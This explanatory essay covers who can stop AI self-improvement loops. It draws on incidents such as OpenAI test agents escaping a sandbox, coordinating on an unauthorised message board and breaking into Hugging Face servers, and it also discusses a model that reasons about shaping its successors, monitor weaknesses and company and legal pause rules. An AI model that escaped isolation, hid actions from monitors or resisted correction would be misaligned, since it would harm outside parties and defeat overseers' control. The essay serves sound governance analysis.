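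Overman and Bayati's guarantee is also less useful to the company when a loop takes the person's place, because it protects the other player in the game, which is now the reviewing loop. The company isn't a player. Suppose the proposer and the reviewer both earn points when the score on the 200 tasks rises. They fully satisfy the guarantee's condition, and both benefit from installing the edit about tests, even though it gives the company more bugs.

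Overman and Bayati have also written about overseeing models that the user didn't build and doesn't fully trust. Their framework uses pools of human or AI supervisors, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Blueprint for Keeping Humans in Control of AI*. Whoever supervises, a company shouldn't rely on incentives alone when it can put the halt in the protected layer. Incentives matter most for routes that the designers have overlooked.

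### A model that reasoned about its successors

Training can also correct a system by changing the goals its later versions pursue. A system could avoid this kind of correction without interfering with an off switch, by behaving during training in ways that preserve its current goals.

In October 2026, the safety lab Apollo Research reported that a model sometimes reasoned about how its behaviour in training would shape later models. Models have sometimes described such successors as future versions of themselves. Such reasoning could protect bad goals as well as good ones. The finding is weak evidence about how often models would resist correction, but it shows that a model can take the effects of training into account. The off-switch game leaves this out because it covers only a single decision.

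OpenAI found that by the end of one kind of reinforcement learning, a model's reasoning about its situation was sometimes so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in training. A model can also recognise a test and still be wrong about what the test rewards. For example, a model being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions may conclude that it should always obey. So an engineer who sees a model accept a stop command in a test can't be sure that it would do the same in ordinary use.

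## Who can order a loop stopped at an AI company, and what does the law require?

At OpenAI, staff who receive an urgent alert can stop a run themselves, while the company's leaders decide what safeguards its most capable models need. The law rarely requires that anyone be able to stop a training run. European and Californian rules mostly require AI companies to assess risks, publish their plans and report serious incidents. Rules for medical software and automated trading are more specific about who must approve a change or be able to stop a system.

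### The test that kept running in June

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It intended the test environment to have no internet access, but agents got out and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them pass the test. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the safety organisation Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents had communicated on a message board that OpenAI never authorised, and 700 of them later joined the attack.

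OpenAI gives the following sequence in its technical report:

| Date | What staff learned | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | No halt reported |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged unusual activity, which staff traced to the test | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the test could continue |
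| July 5 | Agents had overloaded an internal software service and gained administrator access to it | The service, and security tests until July 7 |
| July 19–20 | A tool flagged unusual use of credentials, and staff found the link to Hugging Face | The test, on all systems |
| July 23 | | Reported shutdown of all work with the model family mainly responsible, with its weights locked away |
| July 25 | | All training and use of the main model and of models derived from it |
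| July 29 | Staff had found one more version from the same family | That version |

About three weeks passed between the June alert and the decision to stop the test permanently. The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13, days after OpenAI let the security tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

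In June, the on-call staff considered stopping the test and advised against it, so they seem to have lacked information rather than authority. Even on July 5, the leaders handling the incident didn't know about the message board that another team had seen in May. A person with the power to halt a loop therefore also needs to receive other teams' warnings about it.

It is unclear who ordered the July shutdowns. OpenAI's account attributes them only to "responders" and the company. The version found on July 29 shows that ordering a halt is easier than completing one, because someone has to find every copy still running.

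The company then slowed its other work, quarantining the main model's weights and delaying its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The slowdown included the two-week pause described earlier, and the largest planned run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI's safety framework also committed it to pausing development at the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI determined that its unreleased Astra model might have reached that level. But the two-week pause had already begun in late July, so the formal determination can't have started it.

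### The automatic stop that failed in September

After the July incident, OpenAI changed what on-call staff should do when they are unsure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the new procedure:

1. Automatic monitors examine what the models do, and aim to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying.
2. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
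3. If those teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

In June, the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new procedure, doubt is enough reason to stop. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

On September 20, an agent reached an outside chatbot from a training environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate. The run, mentioned earlier, continued for about two and a half hours after a person began reviewing the alert. It should have stopped automatically, and its failure to do so led to confusion about whether anyone should stop it, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Someone eventually stopped the run by hand.

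An automatic halt can make people slower to act, because when a run continues after an alert, the person on call can't tell whether the halt failed or the run passed the system's checks. A simple remedy would be to have the monitor report whether it ordered a halt and whether the run ended.

The 30-minute rule covers only the most serious alerts, and it is unclear whether this was one of them. If it was, staff took about five times as long as the rule allows. OpenAI later found other cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar routes, and its monitors had underrated the severity of some, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. In some alerts, an agent's failure to get the information it wanted had been taken as a sign that it hadn't got out.

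OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. This was the second such pause in less than three months (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). The company also decided never to resume training the model involved, even though its reward system had correctly penalised the behaviour.

### Who decided that training could resume

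OpenAI decided to keep the September pause in place until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its defences further. For the tests, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, escaped and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

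The company reported finding no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This is weaker than claiming that no route exists, but probably more honest.

OpenAI set the conditions for resuming training and judged whether it had met them, while the pause was delaying its own research. Three weeks after training resumed, METR and Redwood Research published a separate pilot review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

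OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It is also building tools that can halt every test of a given kind across the company, and a system that ends a test if the people it pages don't respond. That system would not have helped in September, when a reviewer did respond.

### What the companies' safety frameworks commit them to

The large AI companies publish frameworks for managing severe risks. These frameworks cover decisions about whole models more thoroughly than decisions about single runs, and the companies don't publicly name a person who can order a pause.

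| Company | What triggers a pause | Who decides | Who can lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A model reaches the Critical level without adequate safeguards | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Company leaders, by accepting the safeguards |
| OpenAI, for a single run | A very serious alert that staff can't clear in 30 minutes | The teams that the system pages | Promised rules will settle this |
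| Anthropic | No trigger that applies whatever competitors do | The company, whenever it sees fit | The company |
| Google DeepMind | No approved safety case for a release, or for some large-scale internal uses | A corporate governance body | The same body, by approving the safety case |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The advisory group therefore has no veto of its own. The board committee, however, can require safety measures, including halting a release, under commitments OpenAI made to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025. That power concerns releases, but the models in the July incident caused their damage during internal testing.

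OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two levels of capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The Critical level matters more for an improvement loop, because a loop can do harm inside a company long before any customer uses the result. OpenAI now plans to revise the framework to cover training more fully.

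The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported.

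Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one careful company stops while the others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It has also made some commitments that depend on its competitors doing the same.

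The policy's threshold for automated research is the one most relevant to improvement loops. Anthropic's models would cross it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress became twice as fast and automation was plausibly a substantial cause. The company's planned response includes better security, central logs of all critical development work and a published risk report with outside review. It doesn't include an automatic pause, but Anthropic (2026) says it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

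Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of these risk reports and must approve the reviewers. These powers give it some control over the evidence but do not allow it to stop a run.

Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework, the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptable, once a model reaches a specified level of capability. A governance body must accept the safety case before the model is released. This version extended the process to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research. The approval covers the use of a finished model, so it may come too late for harm during training.

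### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is the closest European law comes to requiring an off switch for AI. Companies must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to do the following:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
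- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Another article requires organisations that use such a system to give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The experiments on approval fatigue give reason to doubt that people can do it.

Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or serve as safety components in certain products. A coding agent that fixes bugs is not normally one of them, so the article would not require the company in the running example to give its engineer a stop button. It would apply if the same kind of loop edited the instructions of an agent that ranks job applicants. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European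 Commission proposed a delay, which for uses such as hiring would last until December 2027 at the latest.

The Act also normally requires a new compliance assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified. But if a system keeps learning after its release, changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. An improvement loop could operate under this exception if the provider can describe the permitted changes in advance.

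General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under different rules, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through independent experts, and require a company to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU, have the model withdrawn or recalled, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

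These powers mainly concern models on the European market. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack, so the Act may not cover that model, even though the attack reached real servers. The Commission has no explicit power to halt a training run, though a company might have to pause one to carry out a measure the Commission requires.

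A voluntary code of practice goes further by committing its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to continue developing or using a covered model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is close to a duty to pause, but each company makes the judgment itself. OpenAI (2026) explains how its practices align with the code and with California's law.

### What California requires for internal use

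California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers the use of AI models inside the companies that build them. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must:

- publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model it uses internally gets around its oversight
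- follow that framework
- review its safeguards before it uses a model extensively inside the company
- send the state summaries of its assessments of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The publicity may deter a company with billions in revenue more than the fine would.

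SB 53 mostly holds companies to their own published frameworks. It doesn't require a company to name someone who can halt a run, or to halt one in any particular situation. If a framework includes a commitment to pause, breaking that commitment could be a violation. If the company removes the commitment, as Anthropic did shortly after the law took effect, it has to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state can then enforce only the commitments that remain, so a cautious company has a small reason to promise less.

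The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into another company's servers but injures nobody might therefore not qualify.

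Companies have a good deal of discretion in such cases. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for medical services. OpenAI discovered this on August 11, during a review of its models' activity, and told the Australian government 30 days later.

### Stricter rules for medical software and automated trading

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a legal version of the update gate. The agency's 2019 proposal, described earlier, became law in a more general form in 2022. A company that makes AI-based medical software can now submit a predetermined change control plan together with the product. The plan has three parts:

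1. a description of the specific changes the company intends to make
2. a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, including the results each change must achieve
3. an assessment of their benefits and risks

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can install changes that follow it without a new application. Changes outside the plan may need a new application, and changes to the plan itself generally do. The company therefore can't relax its acceptance rules whenever a promising update fails them. In effect, the FDA puts those rules in a protected layer, although the company still runs the tests.

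An open-ended loop would be hard to fit into such a plan, because the FDA can't assess "install any edit that raises the score" in advance when nobody can know what the edits will be. It can assess a specific change, such as "retrain the model on new scans from the same type of machine, and install it if accuracy doesn't fall." The nightly loop in the running example would therefore have to choose from a list of approved changes, much like the 12 switchable instructions discussed earlier.

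Under European law (Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589), an investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, on every trading venue it uses. The regulation calls this "kill functionality". The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order. Its compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill functionality or always be able to reach someone who does. Automatic alerts must go out within five seconds of the triggering event.

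Unlike AI law, this rule specifies what the firm must be able to stop and how quickly, and it ensures that people outside the trading desk can get the switch used. OpenAI's 30-minute target for an alert looks slow in comparison, though a strange trading order is much easier to recognise than a strange step in an AI system's plan. The kill functionality has the same limit as a rollback, since it can't undo trades that have already gone through.

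A proposal published in the National Law Review would apply another part of financial regulation to AI. Brokers must name the people responsible for supervising their staff and automated systems. A company with a highly autonomous AI system could likewise name a senior person who answers for it, has authority to pause it and understands it well enough to know when. More autonomous systems would need more supervision, so a model that changes its own code would need far more than one that drafts emails. This would make it clear who is responsible for the system, but that person would still work for the company.

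### Should somebody outside the company hold a veto?

The best argument for an outside veto is that a company has a strong interest in continuing. OpenAI decided for itself when to resume training in October. The decision may have been correct, but nobody without a stake in the outcome had to agree to it. Anthropic's policy suggests that third parties should eventually decide which AI developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are good enough.

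AI companies currently don't systematically report how much of their research AI carries out, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND. Without these figures, a regulator can't tell when a loop has started to run faster than its overseers can follow.

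Sarma and colleagues also warn that research agents have the same access to a company's code, data and models as trusted employees. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence the development of later systems. Such an agent might also affect the evidence the company uses to decide whether it is safe to continue, which is a reason for someone else to collect some of it independently.

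One proposal, discussed in a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and co-authors, is to embed auditors in AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission similarly stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. An auditor who saw the same alerts as the staff could have asked in June why the test was still running, whereas auditors who arrive months later can only reconstruct what happened. But a company could ignore an embedded auditor's objections unless a law or contract prevented it.

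Critics can reasonably doubt whether outsiders would be competent to use a veto. OpenAI's own staff misjudged the June alert despite knowing the systems, and an outsider would usually know less. The review by METR and Redwood Research shows that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed, but also how much they depend on the company, since the reviewers couldn't confirm that OpenAI had fixed what they found. Outsiders with a veto would need their own right to test the systems.

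Speed is a stronger objection. If a run can do damage within minutes, there is no time to call an outside body, and even the reviewer inside OpenAI took hours to get the September run stopped. The objection is much weaker for restarts, because a paused run does no harm while it waits, so the decision to resume it can take days. A sensible rule would let anyone on duty stop a run without permission, and require an outsider's agreement only before the company resumes after a serious incident. The outsider would need a deadline. Without one, a false alarm could hold up harmless work indefinitely, and staff might hesitate to stop a run if they knew that restarting would take weeks.

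OpenAI paused some of its most important training twice in 2026, for two weeks and for 11 days, without waiting for its rivals and at what it describes as great cost. A leading company therefore seems able to pause briefly after an incident. This partly answers the objection about competition, which AI companies themselves raise most often against pausing.

Anthropic's reasoning is more persuasive for a six-month pause. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face incident. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the call, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access*. If the companies mean this, they should find it easier to accept a legal veto that applies equally to all of them than a promise that each has to keep alone.
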